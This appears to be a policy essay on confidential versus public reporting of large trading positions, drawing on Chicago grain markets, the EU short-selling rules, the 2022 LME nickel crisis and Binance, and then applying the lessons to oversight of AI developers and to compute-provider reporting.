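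This is some evidence that a credible promise of secrecy makes firms more willing to report. Legal compulsion matters too, and secrecy doesn't guarantee honesty. The government accused Arthur Cutten of filing false reports under the same confidential system.

The broader fear that reporting drives away large buyers has less support. Chicago traders blamed the daily reports for falling grain prices, and in 1927 the government suspended them for several months. According to Iorgulescu and colleagues, officials then concluded that reporting had not driven large speculators away, and they reinstated it.

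Outsiders had to trust what the regulator told them. In late 1923 Senator Arthur Capper passed on a complaint from Illinois farmers that large speculators were driving prices down. The Secretary of Agriculture checked with his Chicago office and found that many of the largest accounts probably belonged to hedgers, and that short positions weren't concentrated in a few hands. This was useful and may well have been right, but the farmers had no way to check it.

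The regulator's successes were also hard to verify. In June 1926 Duvel reported that an exchange committee, working with his office, had probably prevented "two of the most successful corners ever staged" in Chicago. A corner that never happens leaves little public evidence, and Duvel had an interest in showing that his office was useful.

Secrecy can also lead traders to read too much into a regulator's hints. In March 1924 Duvel posted a notice asking exchange members why grain prices seemed "unduly depressed". Traders knew he had seen the files, so they wondered whether he knew something about a large trader's position, and members demanded a hearing.

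A regulator can reduce these drawbacks without publishing names. In December 1924 Duvel answered a rumour that Cutten held the largest position in the exchange's history by releasing the previous day's open interest, which was too small for the rumour to be true. The wheat investigators went further and later published the daily positions of Trader No. 12 and four others without naming them. This let readers question the investigators' reasoning, as the doubts about cause and effect above show. It also carried some risk of identifying the traders. Hoffman noted that traders made "rather shrewd guesses" about who was behind large orders, and someone who remembered the trading might have recognised a numbered trader.

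The CFTC's 2008 special call depended on a similar bargain. Dealers gave the agency their clients' names, and the public saw only totals until a senator leaked part of the data in 2011.

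## What happens when large positions are published by name

American regulators have never routinely published futures traders' names. The two main exceptions came in the winter of 1947–48, when Congress told the Department of Agriculture to release them, and in 2011, when Senator Bernie Sanders released data that the CFTC had collected in confidence in 2008. In both cases the names came out after the trading, so they provide little evidence of how traders behave when they expect publicity. European stock markets offer better evidence, because investors there have had to disclose large bets against a company's shares under their own names since 2012.

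### The lists of 1947 and 1948

In the autumn of 1947, grain prices were rising fast, and President Truman blamed speculators. A congressional committee then heard that government officials were using inside knowledge to trade commodities. Congress directed the Secretary of Agriculture, Clinton Anderson, to publish traders' names, according to *Speculation in Commodities* (1947), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press.

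Anderson issued the names in a series of lists. Around the end of December, Time counted 2,050 traders, 99 of whom worked for local, state or federal government, most in minor jobs. Three worked for the Department of Agriculture, but none was close to its grain buying in Washington. The best-known names were Truman's friend Edwin Pauley, an Army official with 500,000 bushels of grain, and Truman's physician, Wallace Graham, with 50,000 bushels of wheat. Graham said that a broker had chosen the investment and that he had sold it when he found out.

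The lists named few prominent officials, which gave a fairly clear answer to a narrow question, but they also exposed many people whom nobody suspected of anything. Anderson's staff could have compared the confidential files with government payrolls and published only the matches, but Congress would then have had to trust the administration it was investigating. Even after the names were published, the Republican presidential candidate Harold Stassen accused the administration of withholding information.

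Publishing traders' names may have discouraged some of them from trading, but the available figures don't show whether it did. In the official report *Futures Trading Under the Commodity Exchange Act, 1946-1954* (1954), Mehl, the head of the agency that then regulated futures, estimated 8.9 million transactions in the year to June 1948, the most in the 17 years his table covers. The next year's total was 18 percent lower. The average value of a transaction also fell by about 18 percent, which suggests that prices had dropped, and lower prices could have reduced speculation even if no names had been published. By 1954 the agency was again keeping individual reports secret and using codes in place of traders' names.

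### The oil list of 2011

The 2011 release began with a dispute over the CFTC's 2008 special call, the survey of swap dealers and index funds described in the last section. The agency told Congress it had found no evidence that speculators caused the rise in oil prices. Three House Democrats doubted this and asked for the underlying data. The House Energy Committee then made a formal request, which the CFTC had to comply with, and the files somehow got from the committee to Sanders's office in the Senate.

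An adviser to Senator Sanders passed the oil speculation data to a Wall Street Journal reporter and to Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen, according to *U.S. oil speculative data released by Senator, sparking ire* (Lynch, 2011). The CFTC discovered the breach when a member of the senator's staff emailed it the data and asked its chief economist to discuss them. The newspaper published its story on 18 August 2011, and Sanders made the files public the next day.

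The list covered at least 219 investors, including banks, well-known companies and foreign pension funds, according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's *As Oil Spiked, Many Traded* (2011). These are some of the positions, which include private trades as well as futures, from Bloomberg News' *Big Banks Bet Crude Would Fall in 2008 Run-Up, Leaked Data Shows*:

| Trader or group | Net position, in contracts of 1,000 barrels |
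|---|---|
| Banks with net short positions, combined | 229,460 short |
| Credit Suisse, the largest of them | 109,655 short |
| Banks with net long positions, combined | 101,537 long |
| Deutsche Bank, the largest of them | 41,338 long |
| T. Boone Pickens, a hedge-fund manager | 1,983 short, out of 145,257 contracts |
| Everyone on the list | 36,327 short |

Together, the banks were net short by about 128,000 contracts, so they appeared to be betting on lower prices just before oil reached its record. But Credit Suisse accounted for most of that, and the other banks were net short by only about 18,000.

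Sanders said the list proved that Wall Street speculators had dominated the oil market and damaged the economy. Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston who has consulted for exchanges, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the oil price should have been lower if the banks had been pushing it in the direction of their own positions.

Truthout's *Leaked Documents Reveal Major Speculators Behind 2008 Oil Price Shock* reported a reply from Michael Greenberger, the former CFTC official who criticised the swap dealers' exemptions. He said a bank's net short position can mislead because banks often act for clients. In a swap like J. Aron's, the client bets on rising prices, but the list shows the bank as short unless it has bought enough futures to offset the swap. Pirrong agreed that the data didn't separate the banks' own trading from their clients'.

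People who knew the names still disagreed about what the positions meant. The anonymous totals from the same survey had been more informative on the central question, because they showed that index investors held fewer and fewer oil contracts while the price soared.

Firms reacted angrily. John Damgard, president of the Futures Industry Association, predicted a "chilling effect" on American derivatives trading and said the release could seriously jeopardise the CFTC's ability to gather information. The association wanted an investigation into whether anyone had broken the law. CFTC officials looked for a leak among their own staff and concluded that no employee was responsible. One commissioner called for tighter security, according to CBS News' *Regulators Try to Cover for Banks Again*, an opinion piece that defended Sanders. Slocum (2011) went further than Sanders in *Leaked Oil Trading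 Documents Underscore Role of Speculators in Oil Price Spikes*, asking for company names to be disclosed every time, within two weeks.

The critics didn't name a trader who had lost money or left the market because of the release. Such harm was unlikely, since the positions were three years old and rivals could no longer trade against them. Pirrong (2011), in *Now That’s Really Wrong*, worried more plausibly that firms would hesitate to answer the CFTC's voluntary requests for data. No study appears to have tested this, and it would be hard to test because the CFTC began requiring reports on many swaps that same year, leaving firms less to volunteer.

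### Europe's public line at 0.5 percent

A short seller borrows a company's shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to return to the lender. The seller makes money if the price falls in between and loses money if it rises.

The European Union's short-selling rule took effect on 1 November 2012. An investor whose net short position reached 0.2 percent of a company's shares had to report it in confidence to the national regulator. At 0.5 percent the investor also had to publish its name, the company and the size of the position by the next trading afternoon. Each further step of 0.1 percentage points required an update. The rule counted derivatives, so investors couldn't avoid it by using options, and it applied to funds based outside Europe.

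For example, the hedge fund Marshall Wace passed the public disclosure threshold in the airline Lufthansa on 29 October 2015, with 0.59 percent of the shares. It reported 0.61 percent on 2 November and 0.71 percent on 5 November. Anyone in the market could follow the bet as it grew.

Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2016), in *Flying Under the Radar*, studied how investors behaved as they approached that threshold. Germany's regulator gave them the confidential notifications as well as the public ones, so they could see positions that other investors couldn't. They sorted the positions into bands 0.1 percentage points wide and compared the band just below the threshold, from 0.4 to 0.5 percent, with its neighbours.

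Positions clustered just below the threshold for public disclosure. Investors held positions in that band 22 to 55 percent longer than in the neighbouring bands, and were 20 to 34 percent less likely to increase them. The pattern appeared only when investors approached the threshold from below for the first time. Investors who had already disclosed a position didn't hesitate similarly, which suggests that the others were avoiding publicity rather than reaching a natural size for a bet.

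Many investors never crossed the disclosure threshold in any stock, and these investors were better informed, judging by how far the shares they had bet against later fell. In a later version of their paper, Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2019) estimated that when an investor was probably holding back at the threshold, the share's return over the following month was 1.0 to 1.4 percent lower than its risk would predict. Someone with bad news about the company had probably stopped selling, so the price took longer to fall. The effect disappeared when the economists repeated the test with invented thresholds above and below the real one.

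Short sellers may hide their positions because companies could shut them out of meetings or sue them, lenders could recall the borrowed shares, or rivals could copy the trade. Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic (2021) found no evidence that investors feared recalls, higher borrowing fees or squeezes, and concluded that investors wanted to stop competitors from working out their strategies.

The data begin at 0.2 percent, so they can't show whether some investors also stayed just below that level to avoid reporting to the regulator. But the investors who refused to be named in public did file confidential reports between 0.2 and 0.5 percent, so public naming deterred them much more than reporting to a regulator did. Chicago grain traders in the 1920s similarly preferred reporting to the government over reporting to their competitors.

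### Fewer short sellers, and some copying

Charles Jones, Adam Reed and William Waller studied the effect on whole markets in *Revealing Shorts*. Disclosure began in Spain and Britain in 2008, in France in 2011 and in the rest of the EU by 2012. The paper uses five such start dates across 12 countries to compare markets before and after disclosure.

Short selling fell, and trading became cheaper because the gap between the prices at which traders could buy and sell a share narrowed. But prices became less informative and took longer to absorb news. The disclosure rule may have caused both effects by discouraging well-informed sellers. Dealers would then have lost less money to better-informed traders and could have offered better prices.

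They also found that share prices fell by too little in the first few days after a disclosure to distinguish from chance, but fell by 5.23 percent more than expected over 90 days. Disclosures tended to come in clusters, especially when the first investor to disclose was large or well connected, but the total amount of short selling didn't rise afterwards and prices didn't bounce back. If short sellers had used the notices to organise an attack on a healthy company, the price should have recovered once the attack ended.

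A cluster of disclosures may mean that funds are copying one another, or that several funds have read the same bad company accounts. Copenhagen Economics' *Disclosure requirement for short positions* (2021) estimated that one disclosure raises the chance of another investor crossing the threshold by 12 percent. The Managed Funds Association, a hedge-fund group that also opposes midweek futures reports, paid for the study. The estimate is modest even though the group had an interest in showing that copying was a problem.

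*See it, Say it, Shorted* (2023) found that markets reacted weakly to compulsory notices, which give only a name and a percentage, and strongly when hedge funds chose to announce why they were betting against a company. The funds built up their positions before these announcements, peaking four days earlier, and other funds then added short positions. The best-known American case is Bill Ackman's campaign in late 2012 against Herbalife, which he accused of being a pyramid scheme. Short sellers may want publicity, but usually at a time they choose, after their positions are in place.

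### Britain drops the names and the SEC waits

Britain kept the European rule when it left the EU, then decided to stop naming short sellers. Its financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set 13 July 2026 as the date for publishing only one figure per company, the total of all positions of 0.2 percent or more (FCA, *Changes to the UK Short Selling Regime*). Investors must still report to the FCA by name at 0.2 percent and at every further 0.1 percentage points (HSF Kramer, *FCA publishes new rules on short selling*).

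Suppose four funds have short positions of 0.80, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15 percent in the same company. Under each rule, this is what others would learn:

| Rule | The regulator | The public |
|---|---|---|
| European rule in its 2012 form | The three largest positions, by name | One fund, by name, with 0.80 percent |
| British rule from July 2026 | The three largest positions, by name | A total of 1.50 percent, with no names |

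The British total shows more accurately how many shares investors have sold short, because it includes two positions that the older rule kept secret. It doesn't name the sellers, but regulators would still need a rule for withholding the total when a company has only one large short seller.

An investor in Britain no longer has to stop at 0.49 percent to avoid publicity. If the German findings are right, the bunching should now fade in British shares and continue in countries that still publish names. Comparing British shares with shares in those countries would isolate the effect of naming better than studying the start of the European rule, because confidential reporting continues everywhere in the comparison.

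The United States chose from the start to publish only anonymous totals of short positions, but it hasn't begun to do so. In 2015, the stock exchanges NYSE and Nasdaq asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to require disclosure of short positions. The SEC's Rule 13f-2, adopted in October 2023, requires investment managers with large short positions to file a confidential monthly report, Form SHO, from which the SEC would publish combined figures.

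Industry groups sued, and on 25 August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the SEC should have considered the combined cost of this rule and a share-lending rule it had adopted minutes earlier. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Fifth Circuit Remands SEC Securities Lending and Short Sale Disclosure Rules*, the SEC had discussed the lending rule's costs when it adopted the short-sale rule, but not the other way round. The judges rejected the groups' other arguments and sent both rules back without cancelling them.

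The SEC's chairman then asked staff to consider changing the rules. The first Form SHO filings had been due in February 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO Compliance Date Further Extended to 2028* (2025). The National Law Review reported that an order of 3 December 2025 excused managers from complying until 2 January 2028. If that date holds, the first month that managers have to report will come more than four years after the rule was adopted. The SEC avoided a fight over publishing individual positions by dropping the names, but it still faced one over cost.

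### Trades and safety findings

None of these studies examined AI, so any lesson for it is an inference. A short position is valuable because its holder has acted on something before other investors have. Publishing the position gives away part of that advantage, and the holder can avoid this with little sacrifice by stopping at 0.49 percent, just below the publication threshold.

Some facts about AI companies are similarly sensitive. A rival that learns how many chips a developer has reserved for the spring could guess when the developer's next model will appear, or try to rent scarce chips first. Developers would probably fight to keep such plans confidential, even though public lists already name them and estimate the size of their finished models. Some would stay below the threshold for public disclosure if they could do so easily.

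A test result showing that a model helps people make weapons differs from a trader's position because the developer doesn't earn money from rivals' ignorance of the fault, and the public is safer if rivals copy the repair. However, attackers could copy details that would let them repeat the misuse, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. An overseer could keep the method confidential while naming the company and the type of fault.

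Deterrence also has a different value in AI oversight than in financial markets. When publishing names discourages well-informed short sellers, share prices become less accurate. If the prospect of publicity made an AI developer delay a model until its safeguards worked, that would be a benefit.

Developers would still have reasons to hide bad safety results, including lawsuits, lost customers and, for listed companies, a falling share price. The research on short sellers doesn't measure these pressures, and they may lead to a worse kind of avoidance. A fund that stops at 0.49 percent still knows its position and has reported it to the regulator, but a developer that runs fewer tests to avoid embarrassing results leaves everyone, including itself, unaware of the danger.

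## Why exchanges and brokers protect their largest clients

A large trader who wants to stay hidden usually needs the platform that handles the trades to keep quiet, and sometimes to help. A platform here is any business through which clients trade or use a service, such as an exchange, a broker or a cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer. Arthur Cutten's grain firms allegedly kept false records for him, and Amaranth moved trades to an exchange that had no duty to report them. Platforms have a financial reason to help, and it grows with the size of the client.

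### When silence pays

Suppose a broker has to report a client's position and the client objects. If the broker reports, the client may take its business elsewhere. If the broker conceals the position, the regulator may find out and fine it. On money alone, the broker conceals when

*q* × *F* > *p* × *P*

Here *q* is the chance that the client leaves if the broker reports, *F* is the fees the broker would then lose, *p* is the chance that the regulator detects the concealment and punishes it, and *P* is the penalty.

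Suppose a broker expects $40 million in future fees from a large client, who has a 50 percent chance of leaving if reported. The regulator catches one concealment in ten and fines the broker $50 million. Reporting costs the broker an average of $20 million in lost fees (0.5 × $40 million), while concealing costs an average of $5 million in fines (0.1 × $50 million), so the broker saves an average of $15 million by keeping quiet. To make reporting the less expensive choice, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $200 million or catch more than 40 percent of concealments.

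With the same chances and the same fine, the broker does equally well by reporting or hiding a client who pays $10 million in fees. It would therefore report a client who pays $8 million and hide one who pays $40 million. A fixed fine deters brokers from hiding small clients but not the large ones a regulator most wants to know about. If the fine is instead *k* times the fees, the fees cancel out and the broker hides the client when *q* is greater than *p* × *k*. In this example, *k* would have to be more than five for the broker to report.

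The chance that the client leaves depends on what the other platforms have to do. If every broker must file the same report, the client gains little by moving. The invented figures below change one condition at a time:

| Situation | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this broker has to report | 0.5 × $40m = $20m | 0.1 × $50m = $5m | Conceal |
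| Every broker has to report | 0.05 × $40m = $2m | $5m | Report |
| Every domestic broker has to report, but foreign ones don't | 0.2 × $40m = $8m | $5m | Conceal |
| Only this broker has to report, but it would lose $500m if the client defaulted, and reporting cuts the chance of that by 4 percentage points | $20m | $5m + 0.04 × $500m = $25m | Report |

The last row applies to brokers that must pay if their clients can't. Such a broker wants to know what the client holds elsewhere, and it benefits if an exchange or regulator uses the reports to limit the client's positions.

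In 2020, Credit Suisse earned about $17.5 million from Archegos, an investment firm that used swaps with several banks to make very large bets on a few companies' shares. When the firm collapsed in March 2021, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. No bank could see the whole position, so each would have gained from a rule that made the others report. In 2024, a jury convicted the firm's founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud that included misleading the banks.

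Once a client is in trouble, though, its lender may come to prefer keeping the position quiet until the lender has reduced its own exposure. News of a huge losing position encourages other traders to push the price further against it, which could cause the default the lender fears.

The formula leaves out honesty, reputation and the difference between a firm's incentives and those of its staff. A salesperson whose bonus depends on one client may lose a great deal if the client leaves, while the firm's shareholders pay most of any fine.

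### Chicago's members and the daily reports

Before 1923, a Chicago Board of Trade member's trading records were private, and no exchange committee could demand them. The new federal rules made members report each clearing firm's position, purchases, sales and deliveries every day. Members also had to list every account of 500,000 bushels or more separately. Saleuddin finds that the reporting of these "special accounts" drew the loudest protests.

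One firm objected that it would need more clerks. Such complaints about workload had some basis, because most firms didn't keep adequate records even for themselves. A committee speaking for Chicago and five other exchanges told the Department of Agriculture that "no good purpose will be served by collecting the data". Some members spread the rumour that enforcing the rules would end speculation, and with it the commissions that speculators paid.

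The exchange's leaders were calmer. John Stream, its president, and John Mauff, its executive vice president, privately expected the reports to have no effect on trading and wanted to say so publicly. In March 1924 an exchange official told the Chicago Tribune that the rules had not unduly affected volume, and in August the Secretary of Agriculture described trading as enormous. The difference fits the formula, because an exchange cares about its total volume and its reputation in Washington, whereas a single firm can lose a large part of its income when one client leaves.

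Clients could also hide their positions without leaving Chicago. Investigators of the 1925 wheat market found that some traders had split their positions into accounts just under 500,000 bushels, in some cases apparently only to avoid the daily report. In 1934 Duvel, the head of the Grain Futures Administration, said that one speculator had used 34 accounts at eight brokerage houses. A broker might not have known about a client's accounts elsewhere, but this speculator averaged more than four accounts at each house. Members who handled over a fifth of the large accounts also delayed the 1925 investigation.

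The law gave the regulator few penalties to threaten them with. The main one was revoking the exchange's licence to trade futures, which would have shut the country's dominant grain market. Jardine, who became Secretary of Agriculture in 1925, called this "an exceedingly serious step" that would require absolute proof of wrongdoing. In the foreword to Hoffman's survey, Duvel recalled that officials could punish some minor offences only by penalising the entire exchange. The penalty *P* was therefore huge, but the chance of anyone imposing it was close to zero.

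### Eight months without reports

By early 1927 members had been arguing for months that the reports were keeping wealthy buyers out of the wheat market and so holding prices down. Jardine accepted the argument and suspended the requirement to report large accounts from 26 February to 31 October. Theo Hammatt, who represented the regulator in Chicago, told Duvel that people there generally saw the suspension as "the beginning of the end for us".

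Officials could test the members' claim, because if reporting had driven large buyers away, suspending it should have brought them back. On 3 May Duvel told Jardine that the large speculators who had entered the market had mostly come in as sellers. They had been short before the suspension, and they kept sizeable short positions throughout it. Wheat prices fell in Chicago while they rose abroad.

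In February 1928 the Senate demanded an explanation for erratic trading in May wheat. The regulator collected records of every account that had bought, sold or held more than 200,000 bushels between 3 January and 31 October 1927, identifying the traders by code number. L. F. Gates, a former president of the exchange, asked Jardine how seriously the senator behind the demand "intended to embarrass the trade".

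The Grain Futures Administration answered in *Reports by Members of Grain Futures Exchanges*, which the Senate received in two parts, in March 1929 and April 1930. The first part covered trading volume and open contracts, including trading in May wheat and corn futures, and deliveries of May wheat. The second covered the effect on grain producers and the causes of the price swings. According to Saleuddin, the officials concluded that the suspension had disproved "by actual demonstration" the claim that secrecy would attract large buyers, and that it had been useful because it settled the question.

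The experiment settled less than they thought, because it covered only eight months, traders knew that reporting might return, and the agency was judging its own programme. Chicago prices may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the reports. The result still counts against the members' prediction that buyers would come, because large speculators sold instead.

The exchange's lobby got a second suspension anyway on 22 October 1932, when another Secretary of Agriculture, Arthur Hyde, lifted the reporting requirement. Prices soon fell again, and this time open interest fell with them. Officials found that large speculators were again selling, which raised the suspicion that some of the insiders who had called for secrecy had used it to sell short unseen. Hyde's successor, Henry A. Wallace, wrote in May 1933 that he couldn't see why a second suspension had been necessary after the first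 had given such conclusive results.

A regulator usually has to rely on a platform's own estimate of how many clients will leave, and the platform has a reason to exaggerate. The two suspensions are rare cases in which officials could compare the warning with what large traders did.

### A committee of competitors

The exchange had its own rules against corners, dating from 1876, but enforced them badly. In one early case, its executives tried to fine two traders for an attempted corner. The board called an emergency meeting and censured the executives.

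An older dispute at the Chicago Board of Trade shows two reasons why self-policing was hard. Traders could easily leave for a rival market, and the offenders were too numerous and important to expel. The dispute was over privileges, short-lived contracts that gave a trader the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell a grain future at a set price. *Trading in Privileges on the Chicago Board of Trade* (Mehl, 1934) recounts that the exchange banned them in 1887. Members then traded them on the Open Board, another Chicago market, which handled about 3 million bushels of privileges a day. In 1888 the directors suspended three small traders for breaking the ban, and others demanded that the directors punish the big traders too. An investigating committee called in nearly fifty members, many of whom confessed, and decided that punishing them all would break up the exchange.

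In 1925, after a violent wheat market that investigators later traced partly to a few speculators, the exchange's president, Frank Carey, tried to strengthen the exchange with a modern clearing house that would guarantee trades. Chicago members still settled with one another through chains of offsetting contracts, so one firm's failure could hurt many others. A bankruptcy in 1902 had caused losses for more than 42 percent of the members. But the old system suited the richest firms, because other traders preferred to deal with members unlikely to default.

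Members had voted down a clearing house in 1922. On 30 July 1925 Carey wrote to Jardine and asked how strong a letter he would send supporting one. Carey suggested that a public threat would work better than a private letter. In early August the directors rejected a petition from 464 members by ten votes to four. Jardine then warned that Congress would act if the exchange didn't, and on 3 September the members approved the clearing house by a wide margin. Saleuddin argues that the threat was hollow, because new legislation had little chance of passing. It worked because it let Carey present the change as an outside demand that applied to every firm at once.

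When the clearing house opened in January 1926, it gave the exchange a direct stake in whether members could pay, but the members, not the clearing house, guaranteed their clients' obligations. That may help explain why firms were still opposing client-level reports a year later, although the archival evidence is inconclusive.

The same pressure led to the Business Conduct Committee. A group of exchange members led by Gates recommended that it work with the Grain Futures Administration, because federal officials would be harder to sway than members who met one another every day. The committee's five members promised not to speculate while they served. It could inspect firms' books, and its decisions were final. The regulator brought it suspicious cases from the confidential reports while keeping the information from other exchange members.

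This was a sensible division of work. The regulator had no clients to lose but almost no power to punish offenders. It relied on the exchange for that, because the exchange had the power, though it also had too many friends among the offenders to act alone. The arrangement seemed to work in 1926, and Duvel said the committee had probably stopped two corners.

The committee could only censure, suspend or expel, which meant little to a rich speculator who didn't need to be a member, and its members still had to do business with the people they judged. From 1927 it became less willing to act on the regulator's cases. In January 1930 Julius Barnes, a grain merchant who then chaired the US Chamber of Commerce, told Carey that he wished for a committee "with backbone and conviction" that would protect public confidence instead of a buyer's or seller's interest.

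The regulator's later evidence supports him. In 1934 and 1935 it told Congress that it suspected at least 24 members of bucketing, which means taking the other side of a customer's order instead of sending it to the market. The committee showed no interest in stopping them. In July 1933 wheat futures lost more than a quarter of their value in two days, and officials traced the turmoil to ten traders who controlled fifteen accounts. The exchange's leaders were furious but took no action.

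The exchange did once punish one of its largest traders, suspending the Armour Grain Company in April 1927 after the firm had dominated the wheat pit for decades, according to the Evening Star's *Wheat Gambling* (1927). But a committee of state legislators had already exposed the firm's manipulation, so the exchange had nothing left to conceal, and leniency would have damaged its reputation.

### Nickel in March 2022

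Nickel futures trade on the London Metal Exchange (LME), and banks also sell similar contracts over the counter, in private deals with clients. Bloomberg reported in early 2022 that Tsingshan, a Chinese nickel and steel producer, had a short position of more than 150,000 tonnes. This was about twice the amount of nickel in the exchange's warehouses. Only about 30,000 tonnes was on the exchange, and the rest was over the counter with banks including JPMorgan.

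Like other swap dealers, the banks usually offset these deals on the exchange, in this case by selling futures. LME staff could see that several banks held short positions, but not that the banks were hedging deals with the same client.

The banks broke no reporting rule by staying silent, because the LME didn't require regular reports on over-the-counter positions. In the formula, the penalty for silence was zero, so even a slight risk of annoying a large client was enough to justify saying nothing. The LME had sought more information about such positions before the crisis and, by its own account, met resistance from its members, who included the dealers earning money from the private contracts.

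Russia is a major nickel producer, and after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, buyers feared for supplies. The price of nickel rose from about $29,000 a tonne on Friday 4 March to about $48,000 on Monday, and early on Tuesday it passed $100,000. Each $10,000 rise cost the holder of a 150,000-tonne short position $1.5 billion.

At 8:15 that morning the LME stopped trading, and it later cancelled all of that day's trades, worth about $12 billion. It had calculated that its clearing house would otherwise have to demand $19.7 billion in margin, which could have bankrupted several members. The cancellation spared everyone with a short position, including Tsingshan and its banks, and took profits from traders who had sold at the high prices. Two of them sued, the hedge fund Elliott for $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street for about $15 million. They lost in the High Court in 2023 and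 in the Court of Appeal in 2024.

The margin figures support the LME's explanation that it was trying to prevent a chain of defaults. Critics thought it was rescuing its biggest customers, and the two motives overlap, because the members in danger of default also brought it business. The courts ruled on whether the exchange had the power to cancel the trades and used it fairly, and didn't have to decide whether earlier reporting would have made the cancellation unnecessary.

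The banks' interests had also changed, from protecting a valuable client's privacy while the price was stable to avoiding anything that would push the price higher once Tsingshan owed them billions. Within a week of the suspension, its banks had agreed not to close its positions or demand more margin while it arranged new credit.

The LME commissioned the consulting firm Oliver Wyman to review the episode. The firm's independent report, published in January 2023, put much of the blame on large short positions that the exchange could not see because they were mostly over the counter. It recommended better information on those positions and stronger controls on price swings.

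In March 2025 the FCA, Britain's financial markets regulator, fined the LME about £9.2 million for preparing poorly for a market crisis. It was the first fine the FCA had imposed on a British exchange. Only fairly junior staff were on duty in the early hours of 8 March 2022, and they switched off the automatic limits that would have slowed the price rise. The FCA did not fine anyone for failing to report Tsingshan's position, because nobody had been required to report it.

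The LME has required weekly reports on over-the-counter positions in its main metals since July 2022. Tsingshan built its position over months, so weekly reports would probably have revealed it well before the crisis, though they would have missed changes in the last few days. The FCA later chose 6 July 2026 as the start of a broader regime. Under it, exchanges instead of the FCA set position limits for the most important commodity contracts and must gather more information about large traders' related private deals.

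The newer rules put every member under the same duty, which is the simplest way to change members' incentives. They also leave exchanges to set limits for the clients who pay them fees, a conflict of interest much like the one that weakened the Chicago committee.

### Binance's most valuable Americans

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, had never registered with the CFTC, and from 2019 it said that it was blocking American customers. In a March 2023 complaint, the CFTC alleged that Binance kept the most profitable of these customers and taught them how to avoid its controls.

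Binance gave its heaviest traders "VIP" status, with lower fees and faster service. According to the complaint, staff advised American VIPs to hide their location with virtual private networks and to open accounts through companies registered abroad. Binance's chief compliance officer, Samuel Lim, allegedly wrote that Binance could not be seen to have American users but "should get them through other creative means". Several large American trading firms remained on the exchange.

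The complaint also described how staff should treat a VIP whose account had attracted the attention of law enforcement. They were to mention that the account had been frozen and investigated, without telling the customer to flee, because a big or clever trader "will get the hint". The platform was allegedly giving a client information about the regulators, whereas regulators normally worry that a platform will fail to pass on information about a client.

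The fees at stake were large. Binance earned $63 million from derivatives in August 2020, when its own records listed about 16 percent of its accounts as American. By May 2021 its monthly derivatives revenue had reached $1.14 billion.

In November 2023 Binance agreed to pay the CFTC $2.7 billion, half of it unlawfully earned fees and half a penalty. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, agreed to pay the agency $150 million, and Lim $1.5 million. Binance also pleaded guilty to criminal charges over money laundering controls and sanctions, which brought the total to more than $4.3 billion. Zhao pleaded guilty too, resigned as chief executive and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

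The CFTC's part of the settlement allows a rough check on whether such a penalty deters concealment. Assume that Binance would have lost the $1.35 billion in surrendered fees if every one of these clients had left. The $2.7 billion payment is twice that amount, so *k* is 2, and concealment is profitable whenever *q* is more than twice *p*. To deter the exchange, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 50 percent if every client would have left, or 25 percent if half would have left.

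This is a simplification, because Binance's managers couldn't have known the eventual penalty when they made their choices, and the criminal case increased it. But it shows why even a record settlement may deter little if executives think they will probably get away with breaking the rules. The payments by Zhao and Lim also matter because they penalized the people who made the decisions.

### The platforms' own reasons

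Platforms defend secrecy with arguments that don't depend on greed. Some of these arguments have merit, but most become weaker when the law requires every platform to report confidentially.

A broker that hands over a client's records without being asked may breach a duty of confidence. In *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank* (1924), the classic English case on a bank's duty, the judges held that a bank must keep its customer's affairs secret but may disclose them when the law compels it to. Confidentiality is therefore a good reason not to expect banks to volunteer what they knew about Tsingshan, but a weak reason not to require them to disclose it. A compulsory rule even helps the broker, who can tell an angry client that it had no choice.

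Position reports can also protect the client, because an investigator doesn't have to rely on its word. In December 1925 the Armour Grain Company passed on a false report about the Argentine crop, and people suspected it of trying to profit. Duvel checked the firm's positions in the daily files, found no sign of a motive, and concluded that it had merely repeated gossip.

**Leaks.** Chicago members feared that rivals would learn their positions, and the published lists of 1947 and the oil data of 2011 show that a promise of secrecy can fail. The risk of leaks is the platforms' most serious objection, because a firm can't undo a leak. But the exchange also objected to releasing figures that identified nobody. In December 1924 Carey condemned the release of even daily trading volume as harmful and unfair, though he admitted at the same meeting that, as far as he knew, it had done no damage.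 A regulator should therefore ask which disclosure would hurt which client, and how.

Business can move away quickly when a rival is close and has looser rules, as the Open Board's trade in privileges shows. Amaranth made a similar move in 2006. But in Chicago in 1927 and 1932, removing the reports didn't bring in the buyers that members had promised. On the LME, trading volumes rose in 2023 and 2024, after members had begun to report private positions every week. Part of the rise was probably recovery from the nickel crisis, so it doesn't prove that reporting drives no business away, but there was no obvious loss of business.

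A regulator can reduce the incentive to move by basing its rules on where the client is instead of where the platform is. The CFTC did this with Binance, which claimed to have no headquarters but served customers in the United States. The approach works less well when the client is also abroad. Tsingshan was a Chinese company trading with international banks, and the LME could reach Tsingshan's private positions only through the members that needed access to the LME's market.

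## Reporting compute

An AI overseer could learn about developers through the companies that serve them, as the London Metal Exchange now learns about private nickel positions through its members. Many developers rent chips, and the companies they rent from know who pays and how much computing each customer uses. Researchers proposed in 2023 that these compute providers check their largest customers and report some of them. The US government drafted similar rules in January 2024. Since 19 November 2026, its export controls have required data centres abroad to find out who owns their customers.

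### Chip-hours in place of contracts

The 2023 proposal borrowed from banking, not from futures, so the following comparison is an inference.

| Futures market | Compute | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Large trader | Developer | A trader can cancel a contract with an opposite trade, but a developer uses up the chip-hours it buys |
| Broker or clearing member | Compute provider | The provider may own part of the developer, or be the developer |
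| Contracts held at the close | Chips reserved, or chip-hours used over a period | Chips differ in speed, so one chip-hour isn't interchangeable with another |
| Reporting level | Usage threshold | The threshold goes out of date as chips and training methods improve |
| Open interest | All the chip-hours available | No clearing house counts them |

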